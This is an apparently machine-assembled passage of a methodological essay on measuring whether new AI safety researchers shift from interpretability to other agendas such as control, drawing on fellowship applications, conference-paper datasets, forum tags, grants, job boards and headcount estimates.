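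Because of these changes, the 52% of presentations that featured interpretability in winter 2023–24 cannot be compared with the 24% of empirical streams (8 of 34) that it had in summer 2026. The winter figure counts talks by fellows across the whole cohort, while the summer figure counts streams of different sizes in the empirical track alone. The 34 streams also leave out Nanda's. Adding it would give 9 of 35, or 26%, but would still count a stream with ten fellows the same as a stream with one.

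Sorting the streams involves judgement. MATS put the Shard stream in both interpretability and control because its work covers both. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page labels Conmy's work as interpretability, control and monitoring, and alignment training methods. Conmy's suggested projects include interpreting reasoning models, finding strange behaviour in ordinary models and building model organisms, so a newcomer could join the stream and do no interpretability. Moving two such streams out of the interpretability group would cut it by a quarter.

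### The figures to ask for

The most useful data MATS could release is the number of applicants in each cohort who ranked each agenda first, with first-time and returning applicants counted separately. MATS would not need to share individual applications. If older forms recorded only which streams people applied to, MATS could instead count those who applied to exactly one. Their first choice is clear, though they may have stronger preferences than other applicants.

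First choices also depend on which streams are offered. Suppose MATS offers ten interpretability streams and ten control streams, and that applicants care only about particular mentors and spread their first choices evenly across the streams. Interpretability gets 50% of first choices. The next year, five interpretability mentors leave and five control mentors join. Interpretability's share drops to 25%, although applicants are choosing in the same way.

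Comparing only the streams offered in both years solves this problem. In this example, those are five interpretability streams and ten control streams. The interpretability streams get a third of the first choices within that set in both years, which correctly shows no change in preferences. The method assumes that new streams draw people evenly from all the others. If the new control streams mainly attract people who would otherwise have picked an older control stream, interpretability's share of first choices within the set will rise even though preferences haven't changed.

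A fixed menu of mentors may also be very small. Summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 have only six mentors in common, too few for much of a comparison. In future, MATS could avoid the problem by asking all applicants the same question before they see the list of mentors, such as which agenda they would choose if every agenda had places. The list of agendas would have to stay the same each year. Asking at the first stage would also include applicants whom the scoring later removes.

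The right cohorts to compare depend on the call. Summer 2025 is the last cohort that had clearly finished applying before Nanda's interview. Applications for summer 2026 closed on 18 January 2026, after both the interview and the DeepMind team's December post, which applicants had about seven weeks to read. Comparing these two cohorts would show the change across both calls, and the cohorts from summer 2024 to summer 2025 would show the prior trend. All five of these cohorts are too late to serve as a baseline for Segerie's essay, so MATS would need to go back to summer 2023 or earlier, when the applicant pool was much smaller.

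A small effect might not show up even in complete figures. Suppose 40% of first choices are for interpretability and each cohort has 800 usable lists. The difference between two cohorts would then have a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points at the 95% level. With 2,200 lists per cohort, it would be about 2.9 points. The invented but generous example for Nanda's interview gave a fall of 2.5 points, which would be too small to detect with either number of lists. A fall of 5 points, the threshold suggested for Segerie's essay, would be just detectable with 800 lists.

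SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship, which both receive many applications, could supply the same counts, as could LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp, which also train new researchers. If applicants' first choices moved away from interpretability in several programmes at once, with the options each programme offers held fixed, a change in MATS's mentors or application form could not explain the shift.

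## Counting papers by agenda

A change of agenda shows up later in papers than in fellowship applications, but papers are public, and large conferences publish a new set every year. To use them, a researcher has to choose which papers to count, decide which are about safety, sort those by agenda, check the sorting, identify the newcomers among the authors, and allow for the delay.

### Choosing which papers to count

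Two groups have used language models to sort the papers of whole conferences. One group's public tracker covers three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026 (except NeurIPS 2026, which has not happened yet). It lists 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 accepted ones. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The ten are the same three, AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics and society. Silva and Oduro sorted the papers into agendas as part of a study of how safety research treats harm to Black communities.

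The two datasets start from almost the same papers where they overlap. Both include 3,669 papers accepted at the three machine-learning conferences in 2020, and their 2025 totals differ by only 70. Missing papers therefore explain little of the difference between their results.

Proceedings have a fixed membership, so two researchers can count the same set. Other collections depend more on where the collector began. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its creator, who was then learning mechanistic interpretability, gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. The language model Claude then read the 3,000 or so that it confidently judged to be about safety. The creator warns that the database leans towards its starting papers. If those included a lot of interpretability, later interpretability papers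 would have been more likely to be included, because they cite one another.

Researchers disagree about whether to count preprints. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, left them out of a study of 12 conferences, partly because they hadn't been reviewed and partly because the same work could be counted again as a conference paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, added preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers, because a lot of safety work never goes through peer review. This improves coverage, but the mix of agendas then depends partly on which 35 are on the list. Anyone using such a list to study a trend should fix it in advance, since adding an interpretability lab halfway through would look like a rise in interpretability.

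Preprints also appear sooner. *The Guardrail*, a website whose creator uses a language model to tag new safety papers every day, could show a response to DeepMind's December 2025 post long before conference proceedings do.

### Deciding what counts as safety

Safety research can be defined by its motive. A contributor to the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an older list of papers on the safety of transformative AI, considered whether a borderline paper would exist if nobody were motivated by that problem. This matches what many people mean by alignment research, but a coder has to guess at the motive, and the contributor had changed their mind about some papers already on the list.

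Silva and Oduro count a paper as safety if it is mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They put work on robustness and explanation for narrower systems in a separate reliability class. Interpretability work counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studies only a toy model. A method for explaining a decision to the person it affects counts as ethics.

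These rules greatly affect the count. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers with labels from Roytburg and Miller, who define safety more broadly. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Of 344 papers on explainability, they classified 19% as safety.

A second comparison shows what the definition does to interpretability in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from papers at five conferences and merged similar ones using a fixed vocabulary. They count 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, up from 27 in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Silva and Oduro report 1,282 safety papers for 2025 and put 32.5% of them under "interpretability and understanding", which comes to about 417. (This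 group also includes monitoring, but monitoring has only 18 papers across all six years.)

This fourfold gap arises partly because the two studies cover different conferences, although they share four, and partly because one counts only the mechanistic branch. The rest probably arises because one study extracts keywords and the other reads abstracts. A paper on sparse autoencoders that never uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" could be missing from the 100. Keyword counts can also rise when researchers adopt a fashionable label for work they were already doing, so the near-quadrupling in one year need not mean that four times as many people took up the agenda. Keyword counts of preprints require the same caution. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, the yearly count for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's preferences, rises from 25 papers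 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method became standard practice outside safety research.

Some ways of finding safety papers are unsuitable for measuring change. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety*, its staff wrote simple labelling rules, kept those with at least 74% precision (the proportion of papers a rule selects that are about safety), and used the resulting labels to train a classifier. The candidate rules drew on keywords and other clues, including a paper's year of publication. Using the year may help to find safety papers, but it could also build a trend into the labels.

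### Sorting the papers into agendas

Like the tracker's creators, Silva and Oduro gave a language model each paper's title and abstract. The tracker uses DeepSeek V4 Flash to sort papers into four broad classes and assign each safety paper to one of 17 agendas. It also scores how central safety is to the paper, on a seven-point scale. Silva and Oduro used two versions of the closely related DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The first screened all 69,290 papers and kept any that might be about safety or ethics. The second, which had much longer instructions, dropped papers in which safety was a side issue and assigned each remaining paper a main agenda.

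| Agenda | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
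| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

The two datasets appear to differ on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and adversarial robustness (making it withstand attacks), but together the two agendas make up 25% of the safety papers in both. Much of the difference may simply come from how papers were divided between them. A researcher who expected newcomers to move from interpretability to adversarial robustness would do better to count red-teaming and adversarial robustness as one destination.

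In both datasets, interpretability is the largest agenda and control is almost absent. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both datasets rely on DeepSeek models and nearly identical broad classes, and all 17 of the tracker's agendas are among the 19 that Silva and Oduro use. If DeepSeek models tend to classify control papers as monitoring or safeguards, both datasets will have the same error.

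Allowing only one main agenda per paper adds to the problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh let a human coder give each paper up to three detailed categories, and Silva and Oduro recorded an optional second agenda. When testing whether newcomers heeded a call, it is useful to count both with one agenda per paper and with several. Someone who begins using interpretability tools to monitor an untrusted model has partly changed agenda, but a single label can record only a complete move or none.

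CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* followed clusters of related publications on a map of science. This method doesn't require a fixed list of agendas, but clusters can merge or split as the literature grows, so a researcher comparing years would have to keep the cluster boundaries constant.

### Agendas that publish somewhere else

These tables understate how much control work there is. In summer 2026, MATS had 13 streams in control and oversight and eight in interpretability. But at the tracker's three conferences, control and scalable oversight together account for 173 papers over eight years, about a quarter of interpretability's total. Newer agendas need time to reach conferences, and many of their papers may never appear at them.

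The tracker's creators warn that they miss workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. Silva and Oduro leave out the same kinds of publication. These omissions include some interpretability work. In a comment on the Claude-built database, a former member of the team behind Transformer Circuits, an interpretability research site, said that the site's monthly updates were valuable as well as its papers. The omissions skew the measured shares if some agendas lose more of their work than others.

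Suppose a conference publishes 100 safety papers in a year, 40 of them on interpretability. Then five newcomers heed a call to leave interpretability for control, where they publish their results as reports instead of conference papers. Interpretability now has 35 of the conference's 95 papers, or 36.8%. Its true share fell by five points, but the proceedings show a fall of about three and no gain for control. A researcher who had predicted a rise in control papers would record a failure, even though the newcomers did what the call asked.

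Arb Research's review partly avoids this problem by listing blog posts beside papers, although its staff say they mostly capture work that could be written up as a paper. Another option is to count conference papers only for agendas that normally publish there, and to drop the control agenda from the prediction. That test would show whether people left interpretability, but not where they went.

### Checking the labels

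Silva and Oduro had a second model from another family, Gemma 4 26B, label samples of the same papers. They report how often the two models agreed, and also Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

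| Decision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop at the first screening | 98% | 0.89 |
| Is safety or ethics more than a side issue? | 85% | 0.46 |
| Which group of agendas? | 85% | 0.83 |

The last two rows have the same agreement but very different kappas because their chance agreement differs. Most of the screened papers passed the side-issue test, so two models that passed nearly every paper would agree most of the time by chance. The figures imply chance agreement of about 72% on that test. Chance agreement on the agenda is far lower because there are many groups to choose from. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided categories, is 0.79 for the side-issue test, so the kappa of 0.46 probably understates that label's reliability.

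The kappa of 0.83 is encouraging for tracking interpretability. But it measures agreement on seven groups of agendas, and control is grouped with seven other agendas, including safeguards and dangerous-capability evaluations. Two models could therefore agree on a paper's group but disagree on whether the paper was about control.

One of the two researchers also judged 131 cases in which the models had disagreed, and sided with the original label in 96 of them. None of those judgements concerned the agenda, and they leave out papers that both models got wrong, which would be the main worry if language models tend to make the same mistakes. The tracker's creators published the classifier's full instructions and its reasoning for every paper, but their announcement includes no agreement statistics. This makes individual errors easy to find but doesn't show how common they are.

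Human checks can be less independent than they seem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored papers to check a model that rated how closely the safety and ethics fields engage with each other. Their kappas with the model were initially 0.48 and 0.38. They then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed with it, changed their own scores when they found the explanation justified, and reached 0.68 and 0.62. Some of their first scores may have been mistakes, but people can also abandon a correct judgement after reading a plausible explanation. Researchers testing whether newcomers heeded a call should therefore report the agreement measured before anyone reads the explanations.

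The check should also measure the classifier's accuracy separately for different years, because a small error rate that drifts would be much more harmful than a steady one. Suppose interpretability makes up 40% of safety papers both before and after a call, and the classifier never mislabels other papers as interpretability. If it finds 90% of the interpretability papers before the call and 80% after, the measured share falls from 36% to 32% entirely because of the classifier. This could easily happen if authors change their vocabulary.

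### Interpretability's falling share

In the data that Silva and Oduro collected, 55.9% of the safety papers from 2020 belong to the interpretability and understanding group, but only 32.5% of those from 2025 do. The 2020 figure is based on only 34 papers, 19 of them in the group, so its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 71%. Subtracting those two years from their totals leaves 343 of 866 papers, or 39.6%, for 2021 through 2024. Two-thirds of those 866 papers are from 2024, so this average is weak evidence about 2021 or 2022.

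The safest comparison is between that average and 2025, which shows a fall of about seven points with a margin of error of four. Over the whole period, though, the number of interpretability and understanding papers rose from 19 to about 417, and their share of everything the ten conferences accepted grew from 0.3% to 2.1%. People kept arriving in large numbers, but other safety agendas grew faster. Silva and Oduro link the change to the arrival of chat models, which increased work on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards.

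The 2020 starting point is also weak because it depends heavily on the side-issue test, the decision with the lowest kappa. In every year, that test removed roughly 1.5 to 2% of all accepted papers. Even at the lower end, this means it removed about 100 papers and kept 34 in 2020, while in 2025 it removed about 300 and kept 1,282.

In the tracker's data, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest agenda from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. Interpretability therefore can't have made up more than half of the tracker's safety papers in those three years. A likely reason for the difference is that Silva and Oduro count the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability, which excludes many of the early robustness papers from their safety count. The prior trend therefore depends on the dataset. Interpretability starts out dominant and losing ground in Silva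 and Oduro's data, but in the tracker's it was still rising to first place in the year Segerie published his essay.

### How outsiders dilute the effect

Even a successful call might hardly change these totals, because most safety papers come from people with no visible connection to the alignment community. The tracker's creators searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for safety organisations, fellowships and funders. They found a connection for 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and for 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Many of the other authors may never have seen an essay on the Alignment Forum.

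If the outsiders don't react, the effect on the overall share is simple to work out:

change in overall share = connected papers as a fraction of the total × change in share among connected papers

Suppose a tenth of the connected authors switch from interpretability to something else, and papers move in proportion. Interpretability's overall share of papers then falls by 0.157 × 10, or about 1.6 percentage points. This assumption is generous, because if a third of the connected papers are about interpretability, a tenth of all connected authors is three in ten of those working on it. If only one in ten of the interpretability authors switched, about five papers would move, and the share would fall by half a point.

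The five-point threshold suggested earlier for Segerie's essay looks very demanding, because the interpretability share among connected papers would have to fall by 32 points to lower the overall share by five. Only a third of connected papers were on interpretability to begin with, so nearly everyone working on it in that group would have to leave.

Looking only at connected papers removes the dilution but leaves far fewer papers. If about a third of the papers are on interpretability, a comparison of two years with 954 papers each has a margin of error of 4.2 points, well above the expected change of 1.6 points. With 150 papers each, the margin is 10.7 points and the expected change is 10. The smaller sample is better, but comparing a single pair of years would still probably miss the effect.

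A connection is an imperfect sign that someone heard the call, because some employees of AI companies ignore alignment forums and some unconnected doctoral students read them every day. The tracker's creators also think they missed around 10% of affiliations. Both errors would make connected and unconnected authors look more alike than they are, so results for the connected group would understate the effect among people who heard the call.

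### Finding first-time authors

Calls to leave crowded agendas are mainly meant for newcomers, but standard methods of studying authors tend to exclude them. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who had written safety and ethics papers, but only 4,564 of them had written two or more. They excluded the other 78% from their study of who works with whom, and they note that their conclusions may represent newcomers less well. Most of the people that a test of these calls needs to study would be in that 78%.

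It is better to identify newcomers by following each author back through time, using as many sources as possible, than by counting everyone with one paper in a dataset. An author with one paper may be an established professor who helped once, or an alignment researcher who mostly publishes reports. Authors can be called new if they have no safety paper in, say, the previous three years. In a dataset that begins in 2020, everyone who published that year appears to be new, so with a three-year look-back the first usable year is 2023.

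Names don't reliably identify authors because many researchers share one and some change theirs. Author profiles on OpenReview, a site where conferences manage submissions, help to tell researchers apart, and the tracker already links each paper to its OpenReview page. The search for earlier papers should include preprints even if the final count uses only conference papers. Otherwise someone who had posted three interpretability preprints would look like a newcomer when a conference first accepted one.

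In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, so a newcomer listed first is more likely to have helped choose the topic than one listed sixth. A researcher could count each newcomer once, using the agenda of their first safety paper as first author. Some newcomers may already have had a first project as a middle author, so the researcher could also check whether including those earlier papers changes the result.

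The acknowledgements can then show which newcomers probably had contact with the alignment community. The tracker lists MATS as the leading organisation for 48 papers, more than any other organisation, and credits fellowships even when they appear only in the acknowledgements. A MATS fellow's paper reflects the streams on offer as well as the fellow's preference. Newcomers with an independent grant had a freer choice of mentor, so it is best to count the two groups separately where the sample is large enough.

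The counts may be too small to show anything but a mass departure from the crowded agendas. If 60 of the 150 connected papers in 2026 had a newcomer as first author (an invented figure), a comparison with another 60 such papers would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Pooling several years or adding preprints would help, as long as the rules for including preprints stayed the same.

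### Allowing for delay

On the earlier timetable, the first conference papers by people who heeded Segerie would have appeared in about November 2024. Nearly all the papers from 2021 to 2024 therefore came before his readers could have had an effect, as did any part of the fall in interpretability's share that happened in those years. The first full year of papers that could show a response is 2025.

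Neither dataset can show whether newcomers heeded the two most recent calls. The data in *Whose Safety?* stop in 2025, and the tracker's figures for 2026 do not include NeurIPS, where the first conference papers by people who heeded Nanda's interview would appear. Without NeurIPS, 2026 is also hard to compare with earlier years, unless a researcher removes the conference from those years too. Submission dates are a better guide than conference years because they are closer to when people chose their projects.

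A small agenda may need longer still before its growth is visible. Khanbayov and Kurban studied five topics that eventually spread across several conferences, and found that the topics surged one to three years after first appearing at scale. They chose topics that had succeeded, so the average of about two years leaves out any that grew slowly or disappeared. If control follows the same path, its absence from the proceedings a year after a call would be weak evidence that newcomers had ignored the call.

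## Forum tags, grant applications, job postings and headcounts

Forum posts and grant applications can show a change of agenda long before conference papers do. Job advertisements and headcounts are slower to show it and depend more on employers than on newcomers.

### Forum tags

LessWrong users can attach topic tags to posts. The site's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page lists the posts under that tag with their dates, karma and number of comments, so a researcher could count them by month. Counting posts is not the tags' intended purpose, however, as LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ* explains that they are meant to help people find good posts long after publication.

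Both authors and other readers apply tags. *Quick Guide to Tagging* encourages authors to tag their own posts so that more people see them, and asks people who know a topic to tag the best posts they have read on it. Users also vote on a tag's relevance to a post. They are supposed to consider both how well the tag fits and how good an example the post is, so a beginner's rough interpretability project may score lower than an expert's on the same subject.

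A log displayed on LessWrong in April 2024 lists 13 posts that people tagged as interpretability in about three weeks. Some authors tagged their own work, but Marius Hobbhahn tagged a research agenda by Lee Sharkey. At that pace, the tag would gain about 226 posts a year. If posts arrived independently, the annual count would have to fall by about 42 posts, or 18%, to exceed the usual variation from chance. The count also includes posts by established researchers, whose choices may hide a change among newcomers.

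The tag includes posts that are not interpretability research, such as a general reflection on three years of working in machine learning and a link to a study of how well language models predict human reading times. Someone who writes a post like these has not necessarily taken up the agenda.

People sometimes tag posts years late. In summer 2020, LessWrong's staff organised a drive to tag the site's older posts, and the interpretability tag now covers posts from as early as July 2018. Late tagging can make an agenda seem to decline. Suppose people publish 40 interpretability posts every month, and readers tag 32 of them at once and another four over the following year. A researcher who counts tagged posts today will find 32 from last month and 36 from the same month a year earlier, an apparent decline of 11%.

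Newcomers' posts are also more likely to go untagged. The staff measured the progress of their tagging drive on posts with more than 25 karma, and in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* they considered raising the threshold to 35 or 40. Beginners' posts often have less than 25. For example, two entries in a self-study journal that link to Arb's 2025 survey had 5 and 13 karma.

A call to leave an agenda can itself add posts to that agenda's tag. Segerie's essay against interpretability carries the interpretability tag, and so does *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, which recommends reading his essay. Four posts near the top of LessWrong's list for the tag date from between 17 August 2023, when he published, and the end of September. They are his essay, a conference announcement, an argument that interpretability could be useful, and an interview with Nanda about the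 mindset of interpretability researchers. None reports new research. A researcher who counted all four as interpretability work could conclude that interest had grown in response to a call to leave.

### First posts by new authors

A better measure would count each author once, using the first post in which they describe their own alignment work. The researcher would start with every AI post on LessWrong, whatever its other tags, and find each account's earliest. Someone who doesn't know the dates would then sort these posts into research or study projects, arguments about which agendas people should work on, and announcements. Only the projects would count towards an agenda's share.

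This removes most of the debate about the call, including posts by newcomers who only want to defend interpretability. Classifying the text also avoids the problem of late tags. If reading every post is too much work, the researcher could use the tags each post had a fixed time after publication, such as 90 days. The public list shows only current tags, so somebody would have to save copies regularly from now on.

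Some accounts that look new belong to experienced researchers who have just joined the site, and some newcomers write under several names. Searching for earlier papers can identify some of the experienced researchers. A larger problem is that forum data miss newcomers who never post. People who write publicly about a first project may also read more essays about research priorities than other newcomers do, so first posts may exaggerate a call's effect on newcomers in general.

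The sample could easily be too small. If there were 100 first projects in the year before a call and 100 in the year after, with around 40% in interpretability, the difference between the two years' shares would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Adding the Alignment Forum would not help much, because it shares many posts with LessWrong and its *Interpretability (ML & AI)* tag has the same description. Only approved members can post there directly, so most beginners' first posts will be on LessWrong.

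### Grant applications and awards

A grant application records what somebody wants to work on before a funder accepts or rejects it. Independent applicants don't have to fit a mentor's project, so their proposals can be closer to their own preferences than a fellowship placement is. But they still have to guess what the funder likes, and someone who thinks funders are tired of interpretability may propose control instead without having changed their mind about either agenda.

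Awards also depend on the funder's choices. Suppose 60 newcomers apply to work on interpretability and 40 to work on control, and a funder accepts a quarter of each, making 15 interpretability grants and 10 control grants. After a call to leave crowded agendas, the applications change to 45 and 55, but the funder still wants to make 15 and 10 grants, so it accepts a third of the interpretability applicants and 18% of the control applicants. The number of awards in each area is unchanged, although interpretability applications fell by a quarter. Awards can also shift because the funder changed its priorities, even if newcomers' preferences stayed the same.

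Funders have good reasons not to publish applications. A rejected applicant may not want an employer to know they applied, and a proposal may contain unpublished ideas. Removing names isn't always enough in a small field, where a short description of a project can identify its author. A funder could avoid these problems by publishing only the number of applications per agenda, but its staff would have to sort the applications by the same rules in every round.

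The Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publish the grants they have made but not the proposals they have rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants to individuals, but Coefficient Giving often makes large grants to organisations, so newcomers are hard to see in its data. Manifund is more useful because applicants post their proposals publicly, including ones that never raise enough money. A researcher could sort first-time applicants' proposals by agenda and date. But people willing to ask for money in public may differ from those who apply privately, and they can adjust their plans after seeing which earlier proposals succeeded.

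In 2025, Coefficient Giving asked for proposals on technical safety and listed the research directions it wanted to fund. Counts of applications in each direction, split by whether the applicant had worked on safety before, would be valuable. They would have the same weakness as MATS's stream applications, because a funder that lists several kinds of interpretability and one kind of control is likely to get more proposals on interpretability. A single round also provides no baseline, so the funder would need to repeat the request with the same directions.

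The money reported for each agenda can be even more misleading than the number of grants. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the second edition of Arb's survey, lists publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. It lists about $6.4 million for control and about $3.9 million for the four specific lines of interpretability work that have dollar figures. The interpretability total is incomplete, because the general entry has only "N/A. Millions" and the entry for sparse autoencoders is similar. AI companies pay for much of this work from their own budgets, which don't appear in any list of grants.

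The $3.9 million is also unreliable because about $2.6 million of it is funding for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the survey attributes part of the same money to work on detecting anomalies in models. Arb stopped collecting funding figures for the 2025 edition, so nobody can use the survey to measure a change in funding between the two years. Even with complete figures, a researcher studying newcomers should count grants to individuals rather than dollars, because one $1 million award to an established laboratory adds as much to the total as 20 awards of $50,000 to people starting out.

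### Job postings

Job advertisements show what employers want to hire for. If a call persuaded half of all newcomers to leave interpretability, companies that still wanted the work done would keep advertising interpretability jobs, perhaps for longer because fewer people would apply. The number of open interpretability jobs could therefore rise while newcomers' interest fell.

Investment can also increase the number of job advertisements without any change in newcomers' choices. Goodfire, an interpretability company founded in 2024, had about 29 staff by 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Hiring on that scale would noticeably raise interpretability's share of advertisements in such a small field. The hiring might eventually attract newcomers too, but the advertisements would come first and would reflect the plans of the company and its investors.

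The 80,000 Hours job board collects openings that its staff think are promising, including many in AI safety. A researcher could sort them by agenda and separate junior jobs from those that require experience. The board is designed for people looking for work now, so anyone studying past years needs saved copies. The Internet Archive may have some, but its copies of searchable sites are often incomplete. Saving the listings every month from now on would give a more reliable record.

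The staff's priorities may affect which jobs appear. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports that 80,000 Hours made AI governance researcher its top recommended career during 2024, replacing technical safety, which had held that position for four years. If the staff also began looking harder for governance jobs, technical agendas' share of the board would shrink even if employers advertised as many technical jobs as before. Comparing agendas within technical safety avoids this problem.

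The number of advertisements also differs from the number of jobs. A company may use one advertisement to hire ten people, leave it open all year, or post the same job in three cities. The number of first-time applicants per vacancy would be a much better measure of what newcomers want, but employers would have to release it, along with how many places they planned to fill and how long each advertisement stayed open.

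### Headcounts from team pages

Stephen McAleese estimated that 604 full-time equivalents were working on technical AI safety in 2025. (Two people working half-time count as one full-time equivalent, or FTE.) In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he lists 70 organisations, of which 67 were active. He found them through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He then looked at their team pages, staff profiles on LinkedIn and published work, and made an intuitive guess at the final number for each organisation.

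Some guesses were far off. McAleese put the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, at 10 FTEs, but one of its members estimated 18. The same member expected the list to miss many academics who work on safety outside self-described safety organisations. The entry for MATS is 20, which probably leaves out most of the programme's fellows.

The published data allow a rough estimate of interpretability's share. The organisations that McAleese puts in that category have 122 FTEs, or 20% of the active total. But each organisation has only one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic are counted under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there and only one is called Interpretability. Moving the whole company to another category would cut interpretability's share to 14%. The count also leaves out Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, because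 McAleese puts all 30 people there under miscellaneous research.

The historical figures are weaker still, because McAleese assigns each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since it was founded. The series therefore lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety staff in 2010. An agenda's share can change only when an organisation opens or closes, so the series would not change if an existing organisation moved half its staff from interpretability to control.

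Applying his method to 2022 gives 57 interpretability FTEs out of 386, or 15%. By 2025 the share is 20%. The 65 FTEs added in between all come from seven organisations founded in 2023 or 2024, and 44 of them are at Goodfire and the non-profit laboratory Transluce. This is reasonable evidence that people were willing to start and fund interpretability organisations. It is only weak evidence that newcomers ignored Segerie's call, because some of the people in those roles had probably moved from other interpretability jobs.

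A more useful headcount would track named people. A researcher could use old copies of team pages to find when each person joined and which team they joined, then check whether they had worked on safety before. This would separate new hires from existing staff, but it would take far more work than estimating totals and would still miss most students and independent researchers.

### Arb's staffing estimates

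Arb's surveys are more useful for a test because they estimate staff by agenda instead of by organisation. The categories changed between editions, but some are similar enough to compare. The last column of the table below gives the range of staff changes consistent with both estimates.

| Agenda | FTEs, 2024 | FTEs, 2025 | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General interpretability (2024) or reverse engineering (2025) | 100+ | 100–200 | Any fall, or a rise of up to 100 |
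| Sparse autoencoders | 10–50 | 50–100 | 0 to +90 |
| Causal abstractions | 1–10 | 10–30 | 0 to +29 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 10–50 | 2–20 | −48 to +10 |
| Control | 9 | 5–50 | −4 to +41 |

Causal abstractions is a branch of interpretability that tests whether a network implements a particular high-level procedure. Weak-to-strong generalisation is a form of scalable oversight that studies how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. None of the five agendas has estimates that rule out an unchanged headcount.

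The figures for sparse autoencoders look like strong growth in the year that Nanda's team gave the technique lower priority, but there was no growth if the real number was 50 both times. Arb's staff also spent about two hours on each entry for the 2025 edition instead of one, and included about 800 links instead of 300, so they would probably have found more people even if the field had stayed the same size.

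The 2024 figure of nine for control seems more precise than the others, but it may just cover fewer groups. That entry lists only Redwood Research and some of its associates, while the 2025 entry also lists the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the apparent increase could come from including groups that already had people working on control.

Adding the ranges together does not give the total staff working on interpretability. The 14 interpretability entries with staff estimates in 2025 add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs, while McAleese estimates 122 for interpretability and 604 for all technical safety. One reason is that the survey's *Methodology* allows the same person to appear under several agendas. Pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" list the same ten people as examples and have the same estimate of 30–60. Arb also includes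 work at organisations that McAleese left out. Without a total that counts each person once, a researcher can't turn these estimates into shares.

Arb's staff used language models to help collect and sort links, which caused some errors. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, pointed out that three works listed for it had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The published list now has the correct titles. That mistake was easy for AE Studio to notice, but an error of 20 people in the estimated headcount of a large agenda might go unnoticed.

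Even careful estimates with ranges this wide would miss a realistic shift. Suppose each true headcount is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, errors in different years are unrelated, and both ranges have width *w*. If the headcount stays the same, the midpoints will differ by more than

*w* × (1 − √0.05) ≈ 0.78*w*

only 5% of the time. Pragmatic interpretability's range of 30–60 has a width of 30, so its midpoint would have to change by more than 23 people to pass the usual test. That is about half of its present midpoint of 45. For control the figure is 35 people, more than its whole 2025 midpoint, and for reverse engineering it is 78.

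A call is unlikely to move that many people in a year. In the earlier invented example for Nanda's interview, 2.5 of every 100 newcomers switched away from interpretability. If 2,000 people finished fellowships in a year, 50 would switch at that rate. If a fifth of those 50 found full-time research jobs, all in control, control would gain 10 FTEs, less than a third of the change needed for detection. If the 10 were split between several agendas, each gain would be even harder to detect.

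If Arb's staff make the same mistakes every year, some of the errors will cancel out when years are compared, and smaller changes might be detectable. They could make this more likely by estimating both years at once with the same categories and sources. They could do so in a 2026 edition, but the 2025 edition covers work up to 30 November 2025, so the next would not be due until about December 2026. Arb's staff told a reader that they were thinking of updating the survey continuously instead. That would make it more current, but a researcher would need dated copies to compare years.

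### Which sources to use

The table below ranks the sources by how close they are to newcomers' own choices, starting with the closest. The delays for forum posts come from the responses to DeepMind's December 2025 post, and the other delays are estimates.

| Source | Closeness to newcomers' choices | Delay after a call | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant applications by first-time applicants | High, though applicants consider what funders want | Weeks to months, depending on deadlines | Mostly private; Manifund proposals are public |
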